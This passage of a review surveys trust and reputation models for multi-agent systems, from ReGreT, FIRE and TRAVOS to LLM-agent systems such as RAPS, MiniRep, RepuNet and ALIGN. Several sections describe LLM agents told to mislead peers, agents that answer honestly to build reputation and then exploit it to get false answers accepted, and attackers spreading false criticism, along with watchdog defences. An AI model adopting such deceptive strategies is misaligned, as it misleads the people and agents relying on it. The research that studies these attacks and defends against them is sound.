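Marsh included importance to capture considerations that usefulness misses, but it appears on both sides and cancels out. It can therefore affect the decision only if it also changes one of the other numbers, such as the perceived risk.

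In Conte and Paolucci's terms, *T* is an image. Giardini and colleagues call the left side "situational reputation", although only the agent has contributed to it. Even without hearsay, a single number loses information. Marsh noted that a trust of 0 can mean that two agents have never met, that one is indifferent to the other, or that a bad experience has cancelled out a good one.

### ReGreT and FIRE

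ReGreT, Sabater-Mir's model from before Repage, adds reports from others. The agent rates each of its dealings with a partner and takes a weighted mean, in which recent ratings count for more. This is its direct trust, *D*. It also averages what informants report, weighted by how reliable each of them seems, to get the witness reputation, *W*. If *r* is the reliability of its own experience, between 0 and 1, its trust in the partner is

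*rD* + (1 − *r*)*W*.

The reliability increases with the number of ratings and decreases if they vary a lot. ReGreT judges informants by their past accuracy and their social relations with the other agents. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) object in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* that ReGreT does not specify how an agent would learn these relations.

They also criticise how ReGreT measures recency. ReGreT weights a rating by dividing the time it was made by the current time. On day 10, a rating from five days ago counts half as much as one from today, but on day 1000 it counts 99.5% as much. FIRE, their own model, uses the weight e^(−Δ*t*/λ), where Δ*t* is the rating's age. With λ set to 7.2 days, a five-day-old rating always counts half as much as a new one.

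FIRE draws on four sources: the agent's own dealings, reports from witnesses, rules about roles (such as a rule to trust members of one's own team), and references that the partner has collected from earlier customers. References help an agent that has just arrived and knows no witnesses, though a seller will naturally show its best ones. For each source, FIRE takes the weighted mean of the ratings, *T* = Σω*ᵢvᵢ* / Σω*ᵢ*, where *vᵢ* is a rating between −1 and 1 and ω*ᵢ* its weight. It then calculates how reliable this mean is:

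ρ = (1 − e^(−γΣω*ᵢ*)) · (1 − ½ · Σω*ᵢ*|*vᵢ* − *T*| / Σω*ᵢ*).

The first factor grows with the amount of evidence, at a rate set by γ, and the second shrinks as the ratings disagree more. The final score is a weighted mean of the results from the four sources, with more weight given to more reliable sources.

The formula for reliability can give an erratic seller and a little-known one the same score. It multiplies a factor for the number of ratings by a factor for their consistency. A seller with hundreds of ratings, half of them +1 and half −1, gets about 1 × 0.5, and a seller with a few identical ratings can get 0.5 × 1. The consistency factor can never go below 0.5, because ratings between −1 and 1 cannot differ from their mean by more than 1 on average, although Huynh and colleagues describe it as falling to 0 when ratings vary.

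An agent that uses FIRE can still look up its own experience separately from the witnesses' reports. But the witnesses report their own ratings, which are images. If Carla has never bought from a seller and only knows that people call him dishonest, she has no rating to send. So FIRE separates an agent's own experience from other agents' experience, which is different from separating what an agent thinks from what people say. Huynh and colleagues also assumed that all witnesses are honest. They admit this is unrealistic and left the problem of lying witnesses for later work.

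### Counting good and bad outcomes

Bayesian models start from a probability instead of a rating. In the beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, each deal is either good or bad, and a seller delivers good ones with an unknown probability *p*. At first the buyer considers every value of *p* equally likely. Each good outcome multiplies the likelihood of a value by *p*, and each bad one by 1 − *p*. After *g* good outcomes and *b* bad ones, the buyer's estimate of *p* is

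(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

TRAVOS, another model of this kind, also calculates how confident a buyer can be in the estimate. This confidence is the probability that the true value lies within 0.2 of the estimate. After two good purchases, the estimate is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.95³ − 0.55³ = 0.69, so a buyer that requires a confidence of 0.95 would ask witnesses. After eight good purchases and no bad ones, the confidence is 0.96, so the buyer no longer needs to ask.

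Witnesses in TRAVOS report how many good and bad dealings they have had with the seller. After the buyer has its own dealings with the seller, it compares the results with each witness's report and gives misleading witnesses less weight in future. Huynh and colleagues consider two possible outcomes too few for many applications. For example, excellent wine delivered a week late would have to count as either good or bad.

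### Broken commitments

LIAR, a system by Muller and Vercouter, judges agents by whether they keep their commitments. According to Giardini and colleagues, it has three levels of reputation, based on direct evidence, indirect evidence and recommendations. If an observer has recorded *F* kept commitments and *V* broken ones at one of these levels and weights them equally, the score for that level is (*F* − *V*)/(*F* + *V*), so six kept and two broken give 0.5.

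Statements can be commitments too. An agent that tells one neighbour that a seller is honest and another that the seller is a cheat has contradicted itself, and anyone who sees both messages can count this against it. This resembles Conte and Paolucci's argument about what a speaker answers for, and it has the same gap, because someone who tells one neighbour "people say he is honest" and another "people say he is a cheat" may have heard both. LIAR separates evidence by where it came from, so it does not need to record what people say independently of what they think.

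### Good experience and a bad reputation

In the second demonstration in the 2006 Repage paper, the two kinds of information conflict. A buyer has made a couple of successful purchases from a seller, but four informants then each report that the seller has a bad reputation. Repage stores a good image and a bad reputation, and the buyer can act on either or both. Sabater and colleagues point out that ReGreT can initially keep the buyer's purchases separate from the bad reputation. But once informants also report their own images of the seller, ReGreT mixes those images with the reports about reputation.

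Suppose the buyer rates both purchases 0.8, each of the four informants' reports amounts to −0.6, and two purchases give the buyer's own experience a reliability of 0.4. ReGreT's trust is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.04. This is almost the neutral score of a seller nobody knows anything about, although the buyer knows a good deal about this one. If a fifth informant then says that she has bought from the seller herself and would rate him 0.8, the witness reputation rises from −0.6 to −0.32 and trust rises to 0.13. The −0.32 describes neither the rumour, which is as bad as before, nor the fifth informant's good experience.

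A Bayesian buyer first has to decide how many bad purchases a rumour is worth.

| How the buyer treats the four reports | Good and bad outcomes counted | Estimated chance of a good purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 2 and 0 | 0.75 |
| As repetitions of one customer's complaint | 2 and 1 | 0.60 |
| As half a bad purchase each | 2 and 2 | 0.50 |
| As one bad purchase each | 2 and 4 | 0.38 |

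The informants have not said where the rumour came from, so the buyer has no good way to choose a row. In the last row, the score is the same as if the buyer had made six purchases of its own and four had gone wrong, so it doesn't show which happened. TRAVOS avoids the problem by accepting only counts of a witness's own dealings, but then the buyer learns nothing from the rumour.

The agent that Pinyol and colleagues built on top of Repage also averages image and reputation before it acts. With weights of 4 to 6, it would combine them in the same proportions as ReGreT does here. Unlike ReGreT, it keeps both evaluations afterwards and can use other weights next time.

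### Trust as beliefs, reputation as capital

Castelfranchi and Falcone also object to bare numbers, but their theory is about trust. They criticise the "quantitative and opaque" view of trust that they find in economics and game theory. They treat trust as a structure of beliefs and goals, and hold that trusting someone requires a theory of that person's mind. The truster's beliefs determine a degree of trust and an estimate of the risk, and the truster relies on the other person if they are willing to take that risk.

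In a simple version, the degree of trust is the other person's competence multiplied by their willingness. If Anna rates the dentist John 0.9 for skill and 0.5 for willingness to take his time, and rates his rival 0.5 for skill and 0.9 for willingness, both score 0.45. The combined score does not show that she could get John to take more time, for example by booking a longer appointment, but could not make his rival more skilled.

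In this account, reputation is one of several sources for such beliefs, along with experience and reasoning. A rumour that John rushes his work would lower Anna's belief in his willingness but not her belief in his skill. The account explains her choice of dentist in more detail than Conte and Paolucci's theory does, but it is less useful for explaining why she would tell Ben about a rumour she doubts.

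Hahn, Fley and colleagues (2007), in *Social Reputation*, take their theory from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and treat reputation as "symbolic capital", a form of recognition that people can accumulate and profit from. They distinguish image, social esteem and prestige, which agents produce by communicating at different levels of society. They use the theory to simulate electronic markets and argue that reputation helps maintain order in them when tasks change or when agents drop out or misbehave.

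Hahn and colleagues treat image as a type of reputation, whereas Conte and Paolucci define the two in contrast to each other. Hahn and colleagues also regard reputation as an observable property, but for Conte and Paolucci, John may not even know his own reputation. The idea of capital does explain why people work to build and protect a good name, which Conte and Paolucci's theory treats only briefly. If John's reputation lets him charge more, he has a reason to invest in it. But the idea of capital does not explain why Anna, who gains nothing from John's fees, would talk about him.

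### Models that cite the distinction and change it

Some later modellers cite Conte and Paolucci's distinction between image and reputation but define the terms differently. *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (Rens, Nayak and Meyer, 2018) proposes RepNets, a framework for agents that plan under uncertainty. It cites the 2002 book for the view that image is an opinion built up from direct experience, and defines an agent's reputation as its aggregated image in the eyes of a group. For Conte and Paolucci, image can also include hearsay that an agent has come to believe, and reputation is a belief about what people say rather than an aggregate of what they think.

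In RepNets, Anna calculates John's reputation from her own image of him, *v*, and her beliefs about everyone else's. If *vᵢ* is what she thinks agent *i*'s image of John is, *cᵢ* is her image of agent *i*, and the group has *n* members, the reputation is

(*v* + Σ*vᵢcᵢ*) / *n*.

Suppose Anna's image of John is 0.8, and Carla's, Dario's and Elena's images of him are each −0.5. Anna rates Carla and Dario 0.6 and Elena −0.4. Carla and Dario then contribute −0.3 each, while Elena contributes +0.2 because Anna's negative image of her reverses the sign of her opinion. The sum also includes John's image of himself, so he can gain from thinking highly of himself. If his self-image is 1, it contributes 1 × 0.8 and raises his reputation from 0.08 to 0.24.

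The result is Anna's own evaluation of John. If the whole town called him a butcher and she had a low enough opinion of the town, the formula would give him a good reputation. RepNets agents also don't need to talk, because they infer one another's images from how they expect each other to act and what effects those actions have.

Rens and colleagues model how an agent's reputation affects what it can achieve, which most trust models leave out. In their example, a proposed trade succeeds with probability 0.9 if the other agent thinks highly of the proposer, and 0.1 if it does not. An agent can therefore consider its own reputation when it plans.

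Baqueta, Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues narrow image in a similar way in *The Role of Social Image as a Behavior Filter*. Their buyers calculate image and reputation with the same formula, which gives more weight to recent ratings. Reputation uses the ratings that buyers share, while image uses only the buyer's own purchases of the product it wants. A seller with a bad reputation can therefore still sell the few products it does well, and in some scenarios buyers became more flexible in choosing sellers. It is unclear how much of this came from buyers using their own experience, because only image distinguished between products. A separate reputation for each product might have had the same effect.

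### Weighting the answers of language models

Designers now use reputation to coordinate agents built on language models, which may make mistakes or try to mislead one another. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, in which each agent has a watchdog, a language model that checks the messages the agent receives. Each agent keeps three ratings of every other agent: the quality of its work as seen first-hand, its reliability as a witness, and its overall reputation.

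Each rating is a pair of counts, *x* for bad evidence and *y* for good, both starting at 1. The estimated chance of misbehaviour is *x*/(*x* + *y*). With each new observation, the agent multiplies both counts by a factor λ of at most 1, to give old evidence less weight, and then adds 1 to the appropriate count. It may also ask witnesses for their first-hand counts. If it accepts a witness's counts, it multiplies them by a factor ω below 1 and adds them to its own.

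Before accepting a report, the agent divides the difference between the report and its current belief by their combined standard deviation. Suppose it has seen two good results from a peer, so its counts are 1 and 3, and four witnesses each report counts of 3 and 1. The estimates are 25% and 75%, and the result is about 1.8. If the tolerance is 2 and ω is 0.25, the agent accepts all four reports and its estimate rises to 50%. With a tolerance of 1.5, it would reject them all and stay at 25%. The test also becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, so an honest witness who is the first to notice that a good agent has turned bad may fail it.

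The paper's rule for trusted witnesses appears to be reversed. A failed test raises a witness's trust rating, yet the agent accepts witnesses whose rating is high. The agent also adds a witness's whole record every time it asks, so the same experiences can count repeatedly. But since witnesses report only what they have seen themselves, rumours cannot spread through the system.

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with some of the agents instructed to mislead the others.

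| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

RAPS can withstand a majority of misleading agents because the watchdogs judge each message by its content instead of counting votes. A model working alone scored 81.7%, so in the fourth row reputation mainly let the honest agents ignore the others. The benefit would probably be smaller on questions the watchdogs cannot judge.

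Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, argue that classical reputation does not transfer to debates among language models. A buyer on eBay sees what a particular seller delivered, but a debate system combines several agents' answers to the same question, so nobody observes how much each agent contributed to the outcome. An agent can also answer honestly until it has a high reputation and then use that reputation to get a false answer accepted. In their example, three malicious agents give the wrong centre for a circle and seven honest agents give the right one. If each malicious agent has built up a weight of 5 and each honest one a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins 15 to 14.

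MiniRep therefore assesses each answer before taking a vote. It checks how far the answer agrees with the others, how a small language model rates it, and whether it shows signs of manipulation, then adjusts the agent's past reputation accordingly. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. This deals with one of the kinds of copied opinion that Repage counts twice.

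Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, using ten agents, up to three of which were malicious. On competition mathematics without attacks, MiniRep scored 66.75% and the best alternative scored 59.25%. Under attack, MiniRep scored 61.95% and the best alternative scored 54.37%. Results on the other tasks were mixed. In a programming test without attacks, for example, a simple majority vote scored 79.5% and MiniRep scored 77.75%.

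In mathematics without attacks, the best alternative to MiniRep was also a simple majority vote, which counts every agent equally. None of the four established reputation systems, including the beta system, did better. The beta system came second to MiniRep only when some agents were malicious. Past performance alone was therefore of little use when all the agents were honest. MiniRep's lead may come more from its checks on current answers, which the other methods lacked, than from its record of past answers.

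### When one score is enough

A buyer choosing one seller from twenty needs to rank them, so it has to combine what it knows about each. A single score is a simple way to do this, and anyone can test it. If a model gives a hundred sellers a score of 0.8, about eighty of them should deliver well next time.

A single score can also recover from lies if the agent can check outcomes. Suppose a seller's goods are fine 95% of the time, and a buyer has counted four false reports as bad purchases. After 20 purchases, 19 of them good, the beta system's estimate is 20/26, or 0.77. After 100 purchases, 95 of them good, it is 96/106, or 0.91. The false reports matter less as purchases accumulate, and the buyer never has to work out whether they were opinions or rumours. Models like TRAVOS also hold witnesses accountable for what they report, whereas Repage does not check people who spread rumours.

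This works less well when outcomes are hard to check. A patient may not find out for years whether a dentist fitted a crown properly, and won't have 100 visits to the same dentist to judge by. False reports can then dominate the score for as long as the patient needs it.

Agents that pass their scores on can also count the same evidence twice. If Anna adds Carla's bad appointment to her score for John and later sends that score to Carla, Carla may take it as independent confirmation. TRAVOS and RAPS prevent this by having witnesses send only first-hand evidence, so these models, too, have to store what an agent has seen separately from what it has heard.

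Storing evidence by source would solve this problem without a concept of reputation like Conte and Paolucci's. Their concept is harder to replace when an agent needs to predict how other people will behave. Suppose the restaurant manager finds Bob's wine excellent, but her guests have all heard that he waters it down. A score that combined her tastings with the rumour would underrate the wine, and one that ignored the rumour would leave her unaware that guests may refuse to order it. If she keeps her tastings and the rumour separate, she can drink Bob's wine at home and serve Alice's in the restaurant.

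## Models in which agents gossip

In most trust models, a witness reports only its own dealings, so its evaluation reaches only the agents it tells. Gossip can travel further because a hearer can repeat it. Several models allow this or something close to it, but they differ in whether a hearer can record what others say about an agent without believing it, as Anna does with the rumour about her dentist.

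### Referring an agent to a witness

Bin Yu and Munindar Singh developed an early model of how agents can find witnesses through one another, for example in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (2002). Suppose Anna wants to know about a dentist she has never visited. She asks Carla, who has never visited him either but refers her to Dario. Dario may have been the dentist's patient, or he may refer her to someone else. Anna follows these referrals until she finds people who have dealt with the dentist, and then combines what they tell her.

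In Yu and Singh's model, each witness divides its belief between "trustworthy", "not trustworthy" and "don't know". The model combines these beliefs with Dempster's rule, which multiplies them, discards the part where the witnesses contradict each other, and rescales the rest. If two witnesses each report 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the result is about 0.82, 0.08 and 0.10. A witness who assigns all its belief to "don't know" doesn't change the result, and neither does a flat evaluation in Repage.

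Carla gives Anna the name of a witness instead of an evaluation, so Anna knows whose experience she is relying on and can count each witness once. But she cannot learn that people call the dentist careless. A rumour without a witness cannot spread through referrals, and neither can a true warning if the original witness has left town or refuses to talk to strangers.

### Gossip in public goods games

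The Rome group studied gossip in a public goods game, where cheating harms the whole group. Each member can contribute to a common pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among everyone. Suppose five people can each contribute 1 and the pot triples. Each contribution returns only 3/5 = 0.6 to its contributor, so each person does better by keeping their money, whatever the others do. But if all five contribute, each gets back 3. In a group of 25, a contribution returns only 0.12 to its contributor, so the temptation to free-ride is greater.

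Members of such a group cannot easily retaliate against one free-rider, because anyone who stops contributing also harms the honest members. They need to avoid or punish the free-rider individually, which requires knowing who it is. Giardini and colleagues report simulations in which private gossip supported cooperation in this game even though agents could not verify the gossip. They also compared gossip with punishment and found that combining the two was a powerful way to detect and deter cheaters. This makes sense because gossip saves punishers from having to discover each free-rider first-hand, but it harms a free-rider only when somebody acts on it.

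Like the Sim-Norm results, these do not settle whether agents benefit from keeping what they hear apart from what they believe.

### Agents that lie and guess what others believe

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models gossip among agents that often lie. Every agent wants the others to think it honest. In each conversation, two agents exchange statements about the honesty of a third agent or of one of themselves. An agent's belief about another's honesty consists of two numbers, roughly how many honest statements (μ) and lies (λ) it thinks the other has told. It estimates the other's honesty from these numbers with the same formula as the beta reputation system.

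An honest speaker sends its own two numbers. A liar takes what it thinks the hearer already believes and shifts it slightly, up for a friend and down for an enemy, so that the lie is hard to notice. Most liars have a 10% chance of "blushing", which gives the lie away.

The hearer estimates the probability *y* that the message is honest. Most agents consider the speaker's reputation, any blushing, and how much the message differs from their own belief. The hearer then adjusts its belief about the target. It also updates its guess about what the speaker believes, weighting the message by *y*, and its guess about what the speaker wants it to believe, weighting the message by 1 − *y*. Suppose Elena tells Anna that John is a liar, and Anna thinks there is only a 20% chance that Elena is being honest. Anna's opinion of John hardly changes, but she concludes that Elena probably wants her to distrust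 him. Repage, by contrast, has no place to record a speaker's intentions.

The agents in Enßlin and colleagues' model can remember a statement without believing it, but only as the statement of a particular speaker. They can't tell each other "people say John is a liar" or even "Elena says John is a liar". Enßlin and colleagues suggest that future work let agents quote one another. They cite Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book among earlier research on trust, but use "reputation" for one agent's opinion of another's honesty, which Conte and Paolucci would call an image.

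Because the agents do not track where others got their information, an agent can hear its own statement repeated by another agent and treat it as new. Repage has a similar problem with copied opinions, but here an agent can also deceive itself. In one run, a mostly dishonest agent flattered the others, acquired a better reputation than it deserved, and came to share their good opinion of itself.

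Enßlin and colleagues ran 100 three-agent simulations for each of several strategies. The least honest agent's reputation averaged about 0.2 under the ordinary strategy and 0.4 when it lied every time, because it no longer made honest statements that revealed how dishonest it was. It did best on average by flattering the less reputable of the other two agents, which was then more likely to praise it in return.

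The most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time, but when the group included an ordinary liar, its average reputation was only about 0.65, and in some runs it was much lower. It kept stating its own view after the others had adopted a different one, and they took the disagreement as a sign of lying. Anna would be in the same position if she kept defending John when her colleagues all believed the rumour about him.

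Another simulation tested how hearers respond to propaganda. Three hearers with different initial opinions of an agent heard it claim 75 times that it was almost perfectly honest. They judged whether a statement was suspiciously extreme by comparing it with the last ten messages they had received. Once propaganda made up half of these messages, the claim began to look normal. The hearer that was most sceptical at first was affected most.

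When the three hearers could also tell each other honestly what they thought of the propagandist, two of them ended up distrusting it. All three distrusted it when one of them used its guesses about the speaker's beliefs and intentions to detect lies. The other agents store such guesses too but do not use them to detect lies. In this example, one agent's use of these guesses helped the whole group resist false claims. However, each result comes from a single scenario, and Enßlin and colleagues chose many of the rules ad hoc. With four or five agents, the liars' strategies still worked but gained them less.

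### RepuNet

Agents built on language models can gossip in ordinary sentences. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduced RepuNet to keep such agents cooperating. They tested it with 20 agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in three situations. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The others were a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the returns.

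After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and rates the partner by assigning weights that add up to one across five levels, from very bad to very good. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. It also updates a description of its own reputation. The agent decides separately whether to gossip about the partner and to whom. These decisions closely resemble the memetic decisions in Conte and Paolucci's theory.

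The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. The credibility rating depends on the gossiper's reputation and on how much of the earlier gossip the listener found unbelievable. The listener stores the target, the gossiper, the summary and the credibility rating, so it can keep a record even of gossip it considers "very uncredible". It also uses the gossip to revise its rating of the target, which also reflects its own experience. If Anna is the listener, she has a record of what Carla said about John, but only one current evaluation of him.

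The next table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. In the energy-saving programme, cooperating means taking part, and in the investment game it means a successful investment.

| What agents can do | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one another and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Rate one another only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
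| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points when agents could already rate one another, no more than the variation Ren and colleagues report. Without ratings, it raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 9% to 46%, though this result varied a lot between runs. Gossip seems to partly replace the ratings, which agents can also build from their own encounters.

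RepuNet's design also limits what gossip can achieve. Its agents can reconsider an existing contact because of gossip, but they cannot contact someone new just because they have heard good things about them. In the energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with gossip among humans. Most of it therefore could not lead the listener to a new partner, and little of it was a warning that might have led the listener to drop a bad one.

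Another limitation is that Ren and colleagues made ten of the 20 agents altruistic and ten self-interested. The altruists alone were not enough to sustain cooperation, which was only 9% in the prisoner's dilemma without RepuNet. With RepuNet it reached 93%, so if all agents played equally often, even the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. But if the others mostly avoided defectors, the rate could have risen partly because defectors played less. Showing that RepuNet works without altruists would require testing it on a population with none.

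RepuNet had a similar effect with two other language models. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 10% to 95% with a Qwen model and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### ALIGN

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether gossip can sustain cooperation among agents that are all self-interested. They objected that RepuNet relied on altruists, and that Vallinder and Hughes's experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) gave agents central access to information about others' interactions. Agents with such access resemble the players in Nowak and Sigmund's model, who see scores directly.

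Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN, a system in which agents learn about each other's dealings from public messages. In the main experiment, nine agents play the donation game. A donor can give up 1 so that the recipient gains 5. The recipient then writes a message of fewer than 150 words about the donor's action in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. All agents can read all earlier messages. No pair meets twice, so a donor can benefit from helping only if other agents later help it in return.

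Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under these rules if agents care enough about the future. Let *c* be the donor's loss, *b* the recipient's gain, and γ the discount factor, which is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose recipients report honestly and everyone refuses to help known defectors. An agent that always helps alternates between giving and receiving, so its total payoff is

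−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses gets nothing now or later. Helping is at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 here. This ratio is the minimum weight an agent must give the future. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, it was the minimum probability of knowing a recipient's score. But if everyone knows when the game will end, nobody has a reason to help in the last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

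Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025, with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped. In the first two columns, the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely, although it stopped after each had been a donor four times.

| Language model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
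| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Gossip increased cooperation with every model. Zhu and colleagues classify the last four as reasoning models and emphasise that these cooperate strategically. They differ from the chat models mainly when cooperating is not in an agent's interest. With gossip and no known end, the chat models cooperated 87% of the time on average and the reasoning models 85%. With a known end, the reasoning models almost always refused, while GPT-4o mini kept helping nearly every time. Because GPT-4o mini also helped when it had no incentive to, its cooperation is weak evidence that gossip gave it one.

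### False messages in ALIGN

ALIGN does not guarantee that messages are true. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers who always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the language models, the regular agents still ended up better off than the attackers. The regular agents compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and helped the attackers less often. This defence requires agents to have some experience of their own or enough honest reports.

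The proof provides only a weak reason for honesty. In the strategy that Zhu and colleagues analyse, a recipient's payoff does not depend on what it writes, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. People who gossip often have a stake in what they say, because they may want to please a friend, damage a rival or avoid retaliation. ALIGN also requires the recipient to write a message every time, so it does not address why anyone passes on an evaluation at all, the question that Conte and Paolucci's theory was meant to answer.

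An agent in ALIGN keeps its own experience separate from the public messages and considers both when deciding. It can see that three agents have criticised John but still trust its own experience that John helped it. This separation is closer to Repage than RepuNet's single rating is. But the message log records who wrote each message, and the writers describe their own experiences, so in the theory's terms the agent learns of a shared evaluation rather than a reputation.

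Everyone can read the messages at once, as on eBay, so they don't travel from agent to agent either. But each reader forms its own judgement instead of receiving a computed score. Zhu and colleagues call the system decentralised, but somebody has to maintain a permanent public log that nobody can alter.

### Gossip Agents

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied how far gossip should travel. The agents do not use language and learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each has an opinion of every other agent, a number between −1 and 1. When an agent sees another do something good or bad, it adjusts its opinion of that agent. It then replaces that opinion with the average of its own and those of all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. Agents rely on their own observations when the radius is zero and all share the same opinion when it is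 unlimited. The network of who shares opinions with whom changes at every step.

These agents can't think well of another agent and also record that others think badly of it. Suppose Anna's opinion of John is 0.8 and four neighbours each have an opinion of −0.6. After one exchange, all five have an opinion of (0.8 − 2.4)/5 = −0.32, and Anna's earlier opinion is lost. Even a neighbour that knows nothing affects the average, because its opinion counts as zero. Repage's designers rejected averaging because of this fault.

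Wu and Silva tested the system in two games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played in random groups of five. Agents without reputation learned to defect, while those with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds. The broadcast radius made little difference, perhaps because agents soon observed most of the others directly. But the comparison covered two limited radii and an unlimited one, with no radius of zero, so it leaves unclear whether gossip added anything to direct observation in this game.

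In the second game, Harvest, ten agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all when none are. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for a while. An agent forms a bad opinion of another if it sees that agent take one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent with a good reputation.

Without reputation, the average number of apples per agent peaked at about 67 early in training and fell to about 50. With reputation, it rose above 110 at every radius, including zero. Wider sharing increased the harvest further and led agents to look after the apple supply better. An unlimited radius also made agents more accurate at firing at those with a bad reputation, but they divided the harvest less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that once every agent had heard of another's bad reputation, they kept removing that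 agent from the game, so it had little chance to recover. A limited radius kept most of the benefits without this loss of equality.

The unlimited radius may have improved accuracy because agents see others in only two colours, yellow if their opinion of the other agent is zero or higher and red if it is negative. If one witness has an opinion of −0.9 and eight others have none, the average of −0.1 is enough to turn the offender red for all nine. One false accusation would have the same effect, but Wu and Silva assume that all agents report their opinions truthfully.

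Wu and Silva's most important design choice is to make an agent's own reputation part of its reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent exactly 1 more per round than cooperating, whatever the others do. Reputation runs from −1 to 1 and is added to the payoff, so the difference between the best and the worst reputation is worth 2 per round. Agents can therefore learn to cooperate for the reward of being well regarded, even if nobody treats them differently. This reward uses the average opinion of the whole population whatever the broadcast radius, so even a radius of zero does not confine an offence's consequences to the agents who saw it. RepuNet got some of its cooperation from altruists, and here Wu and Silva build part of the motive to cooperate into the reward.

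### What language adds and what the programs fail to record

The next table shows what a hearer can keep in each of the four systems and which research by the Rome group or its members each one cites.

| System | What a hearer keeps about a target | Related work it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation game | Its own belief, and guesses about what each speaker believes and wants it to believe | Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book |
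| RepuNet | One rating with a description, plus past gossip with its source and credibility | Giardini and Conte's 2012 article on gossip |
| ALIGN | Its own experience, and every public message with its author | A 2019 handbook on gossip edited by Giardini and Rafael Wittek |
| Gossip Agents | One averaged opinion | Simulations of gossip and partner selection by Giardini, Paolucci and others |

The three most recent systems draw on the group's work on gossip, but none cites the 2002 book or Repage, although RepuNet uses the same five-weight ratings as Repage. Ren and colleagues instead cite ReGreT and Sabater-Mir's earlier thesis, and appear to have arrived independently at the idea of storing a statement along with how strongly the listener believes it.

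An agent that gossips in natural language can give reasons for its evaluation, which it cannot do with a number alone. If Carla says that John left a patient waiting for two hours, Anna can decide that this matters less to her than the quality of his fillings. LRep, the language based on Repage, also let agents ask for reasons, but its designers had to define every type of evaluation in advance, whereas an agent built on a language model can give a reason that nobody anticipated.

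Zhu and colleagues tested whether such messages work better than simple signals by replacing them with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. When the agents were told that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models still cooperated less than with full messages. So words helped partly because agents already shared their meaning, but for some models that was not the only reason. The experiment does not separate the effect of the reasons given in the messages from the effect of their tone.

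A speaker can also express doubt or attribute a claim to others. Carla could write, "I've never been his patient, but people say he is careless". This sentence contains everything needed to draw Conte and Paolucci's distinction, but neither RepuNet nor ALIGN stores that information separately. RepuNet would record Carla as the gossiper, and its summary might shorten her message to "John is careless", dropping the source as people sometimes do when they pass on rumours. In ALIGN, the full sentence would stay in the log, but a later reader would have to notice from the wording that Carla was not reporting her own experience.

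If ten agents wrote such sentences after hearing the rumour from one former patient, a careless reader of the log would count ten complaints. Designers could reduce this risk by labelling each message as the speaker's own experience, a named person's opinion or what people say, as Repage already does. They could then measure how often language models preserve this information when summarising gossip, and whether the models give a repeated rumour less weight than ten independent reports.
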